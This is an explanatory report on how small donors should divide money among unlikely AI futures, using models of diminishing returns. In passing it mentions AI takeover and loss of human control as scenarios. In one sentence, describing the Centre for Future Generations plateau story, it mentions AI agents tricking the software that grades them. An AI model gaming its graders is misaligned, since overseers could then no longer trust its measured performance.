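# Small funders and unlikely AI scenarios

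## The question and the terms it needs

People who fund work on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have to decide which futures to prepare for. AI might go from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, spread slowly through the economy, stall for decades, or arrive by a route that hardly anyone is studying. Some of these possibilities have had years of attention and a good deal of money, while others have had almost none of either.

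A donor with $500,000 could add it to well-funded work on fast takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human level to vastly stronger within days, weeks or months. Or the donor could pay for the first serious study of a scenario they think only 3% likely, such as computers running working copies of human brains before anyone builds a comparable mind from scratch. (Both figures are illustrations.) Judged by likelihood alone, the work on fast takeoff is the better choice. But many able people already do that work, so another $500,000 will change little there. The same sum could be most of the money ever spent on the alternative. This donor is a small funder, meaning one whose whole budget is too small to noticeably change how much good the next dollar does in any well-funded area.

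The question comes from a dispute over *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson about the society that would follow if brain emulations ("ems") were the first human-level AI. Most people with a view expected more familiar AI, made of ordinary software, to come first, and Hanson kept meeting people who were "mad at me, indignant even, for studying the wrong scenario". Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?* reprints much of his reply. He argued that familiar AI got far more attention than its better odds could justify, and that the first people to study a scenario find the easy results. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-range futures, turned the exchange into a small mathematical model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* and broadly agreed with Hanson. The blogger behind Book and Sword, an ancient historian, had doubts, because researchers crowd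 together partly because others on the same topic read their work and catch their mistakes. This is a reasonable concern for a donor, since the first study of a neglected scenario will have few competent critics.

### What it means to fund a scenario

Funding a scenario means paying for research, organisations or policy work that is useful mainly if that scenario happens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research by itself: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to high-school students is worth much less if the date is 2027, because the students will barely have started their careers. The same is true of funding candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach influential posts. Detailed plans for reducing risk with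 existing techniques look best if there is little time.

The word "mainly" matters because few grants are useful in only one scenario. Forethought points out that research aimed at an early date also builds a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if the date turns out to be late. Transfer is the usefulness of work done for one scenario if a different one comes about. Hanson's book probably has some transfer, because Sandberg thought in his review that its central economic argument, that growth speeds up enormously once owners can copy their workers, holds for ordinary AI as much as for ems.

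A scenario is a family of similar futures, broad enough that the same preparations would help in all of them. A single detailed story is something else, and people who confuse the two get the odds badly wrong. Every detail that a writer adds makes a story more vivid and less likely. Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand", yet he expected his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 10% of all futures, and in at least 30% of those where his key assumptions held. A funder who took the one in a thousand as the odds that the book would ever be useful would be out by a factor of a hundred or more, at least on Hanson's figures. (An author may not be the best judge of how widely his own book applies.)

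The same goes for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it goes month by month in places, and that each step was the team's best guess at what was most likely to happen next. But nobody should expect fifty pages of best guesses to come true in order. A funder can more sensibly bet on the broader set of scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research and people lose control of the result.

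A family of scenarios can also be too wide. "AI goes badly" covers futures that call for opposite preparations, so estimating its probability does little to help a grantmaker decide what to fund.

In this report, the field means everyone who funds or does work to make advanced AI go well. The default scenario is the one that most people in the field plan for, whether or not it is the most likely. An unlikely scenario is one to which decision-makers give a low probability, from about 10% down to a fraction of 1%. Planners in other areas routinely take such scenarios seriously. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare AI with defence, where a war over Taiwan calls for full plans even if planners think it improbable. They want AI planners to look for futures that are plausible,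 consequential and under-prepared for. But a donor with $500,000 mostly has to choose among scenarios, whereas a defence ministry can afford to plan for many at once.

### Timelines, takeoff and the main scenarios

Timelines are beliefs about how many years remain before AI transforms the world. Kokotajlo's are short. His median date for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with him. A date is not much use without its milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is old for this subject, but it shows that estimates for two similar-sounding milestones can differ by 69 years.

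Takeoff is what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes vastly stronger within days, weeks or months; in a slow one, this takes years or longer. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* separates takeoff from timelines with an example in which people agree that some time in 2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers, but disagree about what follows. On the fast view, AI then improves itself to far beyond human ability within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot speed itself up that much until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat quicker research. In practice, beliefs about timelines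 and takeoff go together to some extent, since whatever makes AI progress hard tends to make AI both arrive later and take off more slowly.

Six scenarios get most of the discussion:

- Fast takeoff: AI shoots past human ability within months at most, possibly inside a single project that ends up stronger than the rest of the world.
- Slow takeoff with many competing AI systems: AI overtakes people over years, and no one system or owner gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.
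- A long plateau: progress stalls, and AI settles into being a useful but limited technology for a long time.
- A negotiated pause: governments, above all those of the United States and China, agree to hold back the most advanced AI and check that the other side is doing so.
- AI led from China: a Chinese company or state project is the first to build transformative AI.
- Brain emulation: computers run detailed models of scanned human brains, and these copies take over most jobs before ordinary AI can.

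Whether AI takeoff is fast or slow affects which work is worth funding. In a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared AI systems with firms and governments, which are already more powerful than any individual. Law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in line, and he saw no reason why those checks should fail against AI systems of roughly equal strength. If one small project outgrew all others within hours to months, the checks might well fail, and safety would depend more on how its builders had designed the system at the start. So a funder who expects fast takeoff has reason to pay for work on design, and one who expects many rival systems has more reason to pay for work on institutions. Hanson's analogy is open to dispute, since a firm consists of people who can refuse orders, but the two scenarios call for different grants whichever is more likely.

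The plateau is a good test of the rule that a scenario is a family. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, told a detailed plateau story in which progress runs out during 2026 as developers use up the good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. That story has already failed. Kokotajlo remarks that every barrier anyone named as the limit of current methods gave way within a couple of years. Progress could still level off later and at a higher level, and official planners allow for that. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) also allows for a slowdown.

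The best-developed version of the pause is *AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable humans, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance. A pause is unusual among the six scenarios because its probability depends heavily on whether people work for it. A donor who treats the 5–20% as fixed, as they might treat the odds of a technical plateau, overlooks the possibility that their money could make a pause more likely.

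Whether AI led from China counts as unlikely depends on when transformative AI arrives. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks it very likely that transformative AI will come from the United States. For 2035 it sees a substantial possibility that China will be ahead, especially if China can make its own advanced chips, and for 2045 it puts the two countries about level. Two funders could therefore agree about China and still disagree about how likely this scenario is, because one of them expects transformative AI sooner.

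Short timelines make brain emulation less likely too. Hanson said in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that it needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and working models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He said none of these was good enough yet, but all three probably would be within roughly a century. If ordinary AI reaches human level in the next few years, emulation is unlikely to come first. It might still come later, since Planned Obsolescence lists it among the inventions that could follow a fast takeoff, but a donor would prepare for that scenario differently.

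The six scenarios overlap. AI led from China could take off fast or slowly, and either could follow a pause. The Centre for Future Generations avoids some of this overlap by sorting its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. When scenarios overlap, their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

### What an extra dollar does

Diminishing returns mean that each extra dollar spent on a scenario achieves less than the one before. The first $500,000 for brain emulation might pay for a survey of how close the three technologies are and which laws would need to change. The fortieth $500,000 would probably pay for refinements to existing work. Sandberg's model uses a square root, so four times the money buys twice the result. Hanson said he saw returns fall sharply even while writing his one book. He allowed that some topics need a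 critical mass of people before work on them becomes productive, but he saw little sign of that in the study of future scenarios. This exception deserves more attention than he gave it, because a small funder's whole budget could easily fall below such a threshold.

Leverage is the good that an extra dollar does if the scenario happens. It depends on how much the money can change and how much is at stake. Forethought estimates that, if people keep control of AI, the future is worth 30–50% more when AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the upper end of that range, a funder who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. Forethought warns that its figures are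 guesses, but this is the right kind of calculation.

Marginal value is a scenario's probability multiplied by its leverage. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the donor gives fast takeoff a probability of 30% and brain emulation 3%. If $500,000 more for fast takeoff would do one unit of good in a world where fast takeoff comes, the marginal value of that grant is 0.3 units. The study of brain emulation matches it if the study would do ten units of good in a world where emulation comes first, since 3% of ten is also 0.3. So the donor has to judge, separately from the probabilities, whether a first study is more than ten times as useful in its own scenario as one more grant in a crowded area. The $500,000 is a tiny share of the money for fast takeoff but perhaps the entire budget for emulation, so returns may fall considerably between the donor's first dollar on emulation and the last.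 The ten units therefore have to be a total for the whole grant.

### Two questions about money

A portfolio is a division of money and work among scenarios. The field's portfolio is the sum of what everyone in it does, and nobody chose it. Each funder also has a portfolio, which can reasonably consist of a single scenario.

People often confuse the question of how the whole field should divide its money with the question of what one small funder should do given what everyone else does. An example with invented numbers shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose the field spends $100 million a year, and the best division would put $4 million into brain emulation and $96 million into fast takeoff. If nobody else funds emulation, a donor with $500,000 would bring the field closer to that division by putting all of it into emulation. Splitting the donation in the same proportions as the ideal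 budget would give emulation only $20,000, which buys very little, and add $480,000 to a fast takeoff budget that is already too large. If other funders already spend $6 million on emulation, the donor should give it nothing, although neither the odds nor the ideal share has changed.

Hanson addresses both questions in his reply to his critics. His claim that thinkers should divide their attention among scenarios more evenly than in proportion to their probabilities is about the field as a whole. To conclude that he himself should study ems, he also needed an estimate of how many people were already working on the other scenarios.

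## How a whole field should divide money among scenarios

Hanson claims that thinkers should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the odds. He is right if the value of extra work falls fast as people do more of it. If it falls slowly, the field should favour likely scenarios by even more than the odds.

### The rule

Imagine a planner who controls the whole field's budget. The planner's best division is a standard to hold the field's actual portfolio against. For each scenario the planner needs four quantities:

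- p, the probability that the scenario happens.
- v, the stakes, meaning how much better the future would be if the scenario went well than if it went badly.
- a, the money spent on preparing for it.
- f(a), the returns, meaning how far that money raises the chance of its going well.

The planner wants the sum of p × v × f(a) over all scenarios to be as large as possible, while the amounts add up to the budget. (To keep the algebra short, suppose that the scenarios do not overlap and that each dollar helps in only one of them.)

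The answer comes from moving one dollar at a time. If one more dollar for brain emulation would do more expected good than the last dollar in fast takeoff, the planner should move it, and go on moving dollars until there is nothing left to gain. At that point an extra dollar has the same marginal value in every scenario that gets any money:

p × v × f′(a) = b

Here f′(a) is what one more dollar adds when a scenario already has a dollars, so v × f′(a) is the leverage of that dollar. The bar b applies to the whole budget, and a scenario gets nothing if even its first dollar has leverage below b.

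Some large funders work roughly like this. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chooses among causes in global health. It tries to shift money between areas until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in each, and it makes a grant only if the expected benefit per dollar meets a minimum that applies to every area. But Oehlsen adds that the method often gives no practical advice on unfamiliar problems, where nobody yet knows which projects are feasible. Most of the unlikely AI scenarios are problems of this kind, so the rule is better for setting rough proportions than for judging single grants.

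To get proportions, the planner needs to know how f′(a) falls. Economists often assume that it falls as a^(−η), where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. Putting that into the rule gives p × v × a^(−η) = b, and solving for a gives a = (p × v / b)^(1/η). Since b is the same for every scenario, it cancels out of the comparison:

share of the budget ∝ (p × v)^(1/η)

The table covers two scenarios, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. It gives the best split of money between them for three values of η, first with equal stakes and then with stakes three times as high in the unlikely scenario.

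| Total returns grow like | η | Value of the next dollar after spending doubles | Split, equal stakes | Split, triple stakes in the 10% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of spending | 0.5 | 71% of what it was | 99/1 | 90/10 |
| the logarithm of spending | 1 | 50% | 90/10 | 75/25 |
| a curve with a ceiling | 2 | 25% | 75/25 | 63/37 |

The differences grow as a scenario becomes less likely. If a field with $100 million faces a 99% scenario and a 1% scenario with equal stakes, the 1% scenario should get about $10,000 under square-root returns, $1 million under logarithmic returns and $9 million if η is 2. People who agree on the odds could still differ by a factor of almost 900 on how much to spend on the unlikely scenario.

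Square-root returns favour the likely scenario so heavily because the value of the next dollar there falls slowly, so that scenario must receive a lot of money before a dollar for the unlikely one does as much good. The exact split matters less than the table might suggest. With square-root returns and 90/10 odds, the 99/1 split scores 0.906 on a scale where 1 means the whole budget went to the scenario that happened. Putting everything on the likely scenario scores 0.900 and splitting 90/10 scores 0.885, but an even split scores only 0.71.

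Taken literally, the formula also fails when a scenario has almost no funding. Readers of *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the mathematics of giving, pointed out that if η is 1 or more, the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so every scenario should get some money, however absurd it is. Counting useful work that happens anyway fixes this. Suppose ordinary academic and commercial work is already worth $2 million to each of the two scenarios in the 99/1 example. With logarithmic returns, the planner should now divide a total of $104 million in proportion to the odds, which makes the 1% scenario's share $1.04 million. That scenario already has $2 million, so the field should give it nothing.

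### Hanson's two statements

In *Idea Talkers Clump*, the Overcoming Bias post that includes his reply to his critics, Hanson said that even if emulation had only 1% of the chance of ordinary AI, it should get much more than 1% of the thinkers. He would be right if η were 2, since emulation would then get about 9%, but with logarithmic returns it would get 1%. His point about easy early results shows only that returns diminish, which they do in every row of the table. Diminishing returns are a reason to divide a budget, but they do not show that the division should be more even than the odds.

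Hanson soon withdrew the claim in a note added to the post. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had reminded him that when returns are logarithmic, the best amount of effort to spend on a scenario is proportional to its probability.

Hanson's complaint that the field neglected emulation could still hold after this concession, depending on the odds and on how quickly returns diminish. He guessed that ordinary AI got at least a hundred times as much attention, and he offered a bet in which he would pay $100 if ordinary AI came first and collect $1,000 if emulation did. Suppose the true odds were ten to one against emulation, as in that bet, and the stakes were equal. With logarithmic returns, emulation should have had a tenth as much attention as ordinary AI, at least ten times what he thought it had. With square-root returns, it should have had only a hundredth as much, which is roughly the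 division he was complaining about.

By 2019 Hanson's position was close to the logarithmic row. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he said that effort should be "roughly proportional to probability, except with some kicker for extremity of consequences". With logarithmic returns the best shares are proportional to p × v, so his kicker is the stakes, v, which multiply the probability and can have a large effect. For example, tripling the stakes of the 10% scenario raises its share from 10% to 25%.

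Hanson wanted to apply the kicker cautiously, starting with effort in proportion to probability and moving some of it only after people had explored a scenario enough to judge how extreme it was. Even then he would not move much, because the judgement involves multiplying how extreme the outcome would be by how much early thinking could change it, and both are uncertain. This is sensible when nobody knows anything about the stakes. But leaving the stakes out at the start assumes they are equal, which is hard to believe for some pairs of scenarios. For example, a long plateau in AI progress and a loss of human control over AI do not look equally important, even before close study.

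### Sandberg's simulations

Sandberg's *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* uses a simulation to test the idea of spreading out. A planner divides a budget among N scenarios, one of which comes true, and scores the square root of the share that went to that scenario. Each scenario's share is proportional to P^α, where P is its probability. If α is 0 the split is even, if α is 1 it matches the probabilities, and a higher α favours the likely scenarios further. The simulation draws the probabilities at random many times and records the average score.

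This α does the same job as 1/η, so if the planner knows the probabilities the best value for square-root returns is exactly 2. With two scenarios, an even split always scores 0.71, and Sandberg found that favouring the likelier one raised the average to about 0.8. Concentration made the results more variable, but the planner still beat the even split about three times in four. The averages are also simple to work out directly:

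| How the planner divides the budget | Average score, 2 scenarios | Average score, 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly (α = 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| In proportion to the odds (α = 1) | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| In proportion to the squared odds (α = 2) | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Everything on the favourite | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Dividing money among scenarios in proportion to how likely they are is either the best rule or only slightly worse. Funding only the most likely scenario is tolerable when there are two, but with a hundred it is half as good as dividing the money evenly.

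Sandberg had expected the simulations to support spreading money out, and remarked that the results did not fit his intuitions or Hanson's. He attributed this to the planner's perfect knowledge of the odds, so he ran the opposite case, in which the planner's estimates are pure noise, drawn from the same distribution as the true probabilities but unrelated to them. An even split was then best, because every scenario is equally likely given what the planner really knows, and with diminishing returns an uneven split among equally likely scenarios does worse. Sandberg called the loss from trusting the noise rather mild. That is fair for two scenarios, where dividing money in proportion to the squared estimates scores 0.62, against 0.71 for an even split. With a hundred scenarios the scores are 0.07 and 0.10, a loss of nearly 30%.

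For the cases in between, Sandberg mixed the true probabilities (weight β) with random ones (weight 1 − β). The best α rose with β, and he fitted it as α ≈ 4β. The fit fails at full information (β = 1), where it gives an α of 4 but the exact answer is 2.

The best α is also exactly 2 when β is one half, which is where the fit works. A half-and-half blend gives equal weight to the true figure and the random one, so the blend is the best available estimate of the truth, and the planner should square it as if it were the real probability. Between one half and 1, the best α rises somewhat above 2 and then comes back down, because a little noise squeezes the estimates towards the middle and the planner has to stretch them out again.

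The planner's expected total is the sum of each scenario's probability times its result, so only the best estimate of each probability matters, and doubt about that estimate does not change the split. But it is a mistake to use raw estimates that imply more knowledge than anyone has. Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 90/10, and the planner gives half the weight to the forecast and half to an even guess. The planner's own odds are then 70/30. With logarithmic returns, the money should be split 70/30 too. With square-root returns, it should be split about 84/16, which is still more even than the forecaster's 90/10. So ignorance can make Hanson's claim hold even when the returns curve favors a split more uneven than the planner's odds, as long as the split is compared with the forecaster's stated odds.

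Sandberg still sided with Hanson, because there are very many possible futures and extra forecasting work soon stops improving the odds. When he let the planner spend part of the budget on better estimates, the gain was small. He acknowledged how much the square root mattered, and thought a logarithm would have made the differences between rules smaller still.

### Why people assume logarithmic returns

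Cotton-Barratt made the usual case for logarithmic returns in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The argument applies to problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people cannot guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence. It does not apply to giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people can estimate.

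He supposes that a problem has a threshold D. Work on it achieves nothing until total spending reaches D, and then the problem is solved. Nobody knows D, and as a rough test of real ignorance, no tenfold range of costs should hold more than 30% of the probability. The beliefs then spread widely over several powers of ten, and he treats them as flat on a logarithmic scale between some lowest plausible cost x and some highest plausible cost y. The chance of having solved the problem by the time spending reaches z is then

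log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If, for example, the lowest plausible cost is $1 million and the highest is $10 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling adds about 7.5 points, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of one more dollar is therefore proportional to 1/z, which is the case where η equals 1.

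Cotton-Barratt names two situations where this fails. Some tasks have a large, predictable part that someone must pay for before anything can succeed. A negotiated pause may be like this, since inspectors and monitoring equipment would cost a certain minimum however well the treaty was designed. Other tasks have a known but slow method, which caps the cost. If a problem might be impossible, he would multiply the whole curve by the chance that a solution exists, which doesn't change its shape.

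A single threshold also leaves out what people learn by failing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models someone who can spend resources to think of new approaches, each of which may be sound or hopeless, to a problem that may be easy or hard. After a long failure, the solver cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem was hard. The best plan therefore alternates between trying new ideas and returning to abandoned ones, which would never make sense if the solver knew the difficulty. For a planner, this means that a scenario's returns depend on how researchers spend the money as well as on how much there is, so ten teams working on one idea would have a different returns curve from ten teams working on ten ideas.

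A scenario usually contains many problems, which calls for a different argument for logarithmic returns. In a pair of companion essays, Cotton-Barratt supposes that the difficulties of a field's problems spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. Solving all the problems in the next power of ten then costs ten times as much as in the last and yields roughly the same benefit, so returns are again logarithmic. He checked this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers working on all of them at once. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2, about what a square root would give.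 With 200 problems, that factor was 1.9. He suspected that the slower fall was an artefact, because researchers in his model run out of problems, while in real fields new ones keep appearing.

People often assume that progress is logarithmic in funding, partly because many donors score a problem by its importance, its tractability and how neglected it is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that if importance and tractability stay fixed as money comes in, progress has to be logarithmic. Anyone who gives a cause one tractability score for all levels of funding has therefore assumed logarithmic progress, perhaps without noticing.

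### Evidence on the real curve

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from the history of science. As Cotton-Barratt recounts, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, and inferred that returns are logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States follow the same pattern, although it is unclear whether this is because the easy drugs have already been found. Gros's *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* examines two more cases, the steady rise in life expectancy over 170 years and the slow improvement of weather forecasts. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1* includes a graph by economists who found that research productivity has fallen as the number of researchers has grown. Together these cases are good evidence that returns diminish in mature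 fields, but weaker evidence for one exact curve, since many other things changed over the same decades.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) used publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics to study how results grow with manpower. A logarithm fitted the disciplines as they matured, but a square root fitted their early phases better. The finding about early phases matters most for unlikely scenarios. The ratio between manpower and results fluctuated a good deal, and the paper measured results by the number of first-rate contributors, which is only a rough stand-in for progress.

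Nearly all unlikely scenarios are young fields, so they are probably on the square-root part of the curve. In the 99/1 example with $100 million, if every scenario has square-root returns up to $10 million and logarithmic returns after that, the 1% scenario should get about $100,000, a tenth of what it would get under logarithmic returns alone. With 90/10 odds, the unlikely scenario still gets its $10 million, because that is enough to carry it out of the early phase. The logarithm therefore overstates the case for funding the least likely scenarios most, because it puts a very high value on the first few dollars, which the early records of those two disciplines do not support.

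Funders' estimates mostly point to an η of 1 or less. The Pareto post reports that Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities working in poor countries, and that it treats grantmaking in general as logarithmic (η = 1) by default. At 0.375, the 90/10 pair would split 99.7 to 0.3. According to the post, a grantmaker can estimate η from how much more money could be put to good use if the funding bar were half as high. If the amount doubles, η is 1. If it quadruples, η is 0.5, and if it grows by about 40%, η is 2.

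Returns diminish faster for some kinds of work than for others. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives the example of a malaria charity whose first $10 million does 1,100 units of good per dollar and whose next $10 million does 1,000, because it can hand out bednets in another region. For a charity that researches new malaria treatments, the example figures are 2,000 and then 500, because it may not find enough specialists to hire. Even that fall corresponds to an η of only about 0.7, if nobody had funded the work before and one smooth curve fits both grants. Research on AI scenarios looks more like the research charity.

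There is also a case for η above 1. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an essay on how donors should invest, models the returns to their giving as diminishing faster than a logarithm implies. A commenter objected that the curve for philanthropy as a whole can be much flatter than the curve for any one cause. The same should hold for a scenario and the individual projects within it.

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives a reason why returns to research might diminish that fast. If lines of inquiry differ enormously in promise and people can tell which are best, they pursue the best ones first, and the progress available from the rest adds up to a limited amount, so total progress approaches a ceiling. When η is 2, each doubling of the money halves the remaining distance to the ceiling.

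Early work on brain emulation might be like this. After two or three good studies of the law and economics of copied workers, there may be little more to learn until brain scanning improves. Work on keeping a fast takeoff under control, a problem of unknown difficulty, may keep logarithmic returns for much longer. If so, no single η fits both, and the planner has to go back to comparing the value of the next dollar in each. If the field's budget quadrupled, the work on fast takeoff should get about four times as much money and the work on emulation only about twice as much.

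The choice of returns curve can change the answer even when everything else stays the same. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied logarithmic returns to AI safety and warned that the assumption "was doing quite a bit of work" in his results. He also counted all the resources a problem would receive before anyone needed the solution, including money not yet spent. By that measure, a scenario with a tiny budget today is not neglected if it will receive a great deal of money in time.

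## What one small funder should do, given everyone else's spending

A small funder can add money to a scenario but has to take everyone else's spending as given, whereas a planner who controls the whole field's budget can also move money between scenarios. The small funder's problem is simpler because it doesn't have to divide the field's budget among scenarios. It only has to find the scenario where the next dollar does the most good.

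### Probability divided by money

Let R be the amount that everyone else spends on a scenario. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is worth 1/R, so if the stakes are equal its marginal value is

p / R

and a small funder should back the scenario where this figure is highest. If there are only two scenarios, the unlikely one wins when its share of the probability is larger than its share of the money. (Equal stakes are a simplification, but Hanson might accept it. According to AI Impacts, he doesn't think AI is much worse than other future scenarios in how much future value it is likely to destroy.)

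Hanson defended his work on brain emulation by arguing that perhaps a hundred times more people worked on standard AI, which was probably not a hundred times as likely. Sandberg repeats this in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* The argument requires only a guess at how much likelier standard AI is than emulation, which is easier than estimating how likely emulation is. If returns are logarithmic and standard AI is ten times as likely, the odds in Hanson's bet, one more person studying emulation would be worth ten more studying standard AI.

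Suppose the default scenario has a probability of 60% and $200 million of funding, and an unlikely scenario has a probability of 3% and $2 million. (These figures, like all others in this section without a source, are illustrations.) With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does five times as much expected good if spent on the unlikely scenario, because the default is twenty times as likely but has a hundred times as much money. The advantage shrinks as the unlikely scenario gets more money and disappears at $10 million, so there is room for $8 million more. After a $500,000 donation, the next dollar still does four times as much expected good there as in the default.

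Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption | Value of a dollar in the unlikely scenario, compared with one in the default |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 5 times as much |
| Square-root returns | half as much |
| Square-root returns up to $10 million, logarithmic after that | 2.2 times as much |
| Logarithmic returns, true probability 0.5% instead of 3% | 0.83 times as much |

With square-root returns, the hundredfold difference in money makes only a tenfold difference in marginal returns, so the default scenario is the better choice by two to one. Still assuming square-root returns, the unlikely scenario would be the better choice only if everyone else spent less than $500,000 on it. The two scenarios tie when η, the steepness of diminishing returns, is about 0.65.

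The mixed curve is probably the most realistic of these. It follows the nineteenth-century publication records, and Cotton-Barratt also expects the logarithmic rule to break down at the very start of a field. A scenario with $2 million is surely in its early phase, and one with $200 million may well be past it. On the mixed curve, the unlikely scenario is the better one to fund as long as the early phase ends before spending reaches $50 million. I would not put much weight on the exact factor of 2.2, but a donor who rejects the unlikely scenario because of square-root returns has to believe that the default scenario is still in its early phase too.

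If returns are logarithmic, funding the unlikely scenario is the better choice only if its probability is above 0.6%. A donor who estimates 3% could therefore be too high by a factor of almost five and still be right to fund it, but if the true probability is 0.5%, the default is the better choice. Estimates of such small probabilities can easily be off by that much.

### One scenario, not several

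A small funder who has found the best option should usually put everything into it. *The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, explains why. If the good an option does varies smoothly with its funding, a small donation barely changes how much good the next dollar does there. The donation therefore does the most good when all of it goes to the option where an extra dollar does the most. In the example with logarithmic returns, a donor who splits $500,000 equally between the two scenarios does 36% less good than one who gives it all to the unlikely scenario.

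Not knowing which option is best doesn't give a small funder a reason to split its money, because its best guess for the first dollar is still its best guess for the last. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate between two bloggers, Ozy thinks most individuals should give to a single charity, though different people should choose different ones. Scott replies that the usual case for spreading money confuses two ideas, low-hanging fruit and aversion to disaster. Low-hanging fruit is a good reason for the field to spread its money, but a small donation uses up very little of it.

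Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that a donor may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Suppose a donor has $200 to give to two charities. One does two units of good per $100 and the other does one, but the donor thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Giving everything to one charity does either two or four units of good, while splitting the money evenly does three for certain. A donor who cares only about the average is indifferent, but one who gives bad outcomes extra weight splits the money.

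The cautious donor's answer changes once other people are giving too. Suppose they have already given $200 to A. If the donor gives the whole $200 to B, the combined total is six units whichever charity works. If the donor splits the money, the total is seven or five. So a cautious donor should give everything to B, to hedge everyone's combined bet. In the AI example, other people spend $198 million more on the default than on the unlikely scenario, so this kind of caution could be a reason to put the whole donation into the unlikely one. But if the default would be far more dangerous, a cautious donor might prefer to give everything to that instead.

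Buchak's argument for splitting still applies to donors who care about the difference their own money makes, whatever anyone else does. But this seems an odd thing to care about if the aim is for AI to go well. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects any risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare, and argues that the best reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grantmakers.

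Small funders still have a few reasons to split their money, and these matter more for unlikely scenarios than for popular causes. *Counterfactual Giving* treats the returns to a typical donation as constant, because Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023 and one person's contribution is tiny by comparison. A donor who gives $500,000 to a scenario with $2 million in funding can't assume constant returns. The best team may be able to use only $300,000 this year, in which case the rest should go to the next best project, quite possibly in the same scenario. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, makes a similar exception for start-up charities, which cannot grow instantly. He also thinks donors can learn from spreading money among them. Splitting also makes sense when a donor can fill small, known funding gaps in two projects.

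The larger a donor's budget, the more they need to split it between scenarios. A donor with $20 million would do best to put about $8.6 million into the unlikely scenario and the rest into the default, so the advice for small funders no longer applies at that size.

### Projects that cost more than the donor has

The calculations so far assume that even a few thousand dollars buys something useful, but in practice a study needs someone's salary for a year or more. In 2015 Hanson asked the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, to fund a study of a different neglected scenario, in which AI develops much like other software. *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (Hanson 2015) budgeted $24,048 for overheads, which the sponsor limited to 10% of direct costs, so the total budget must have been at least about $264,000. A donor with $500,000 could pay for only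 one such study, and a donor with $50,000 could not pay for any.

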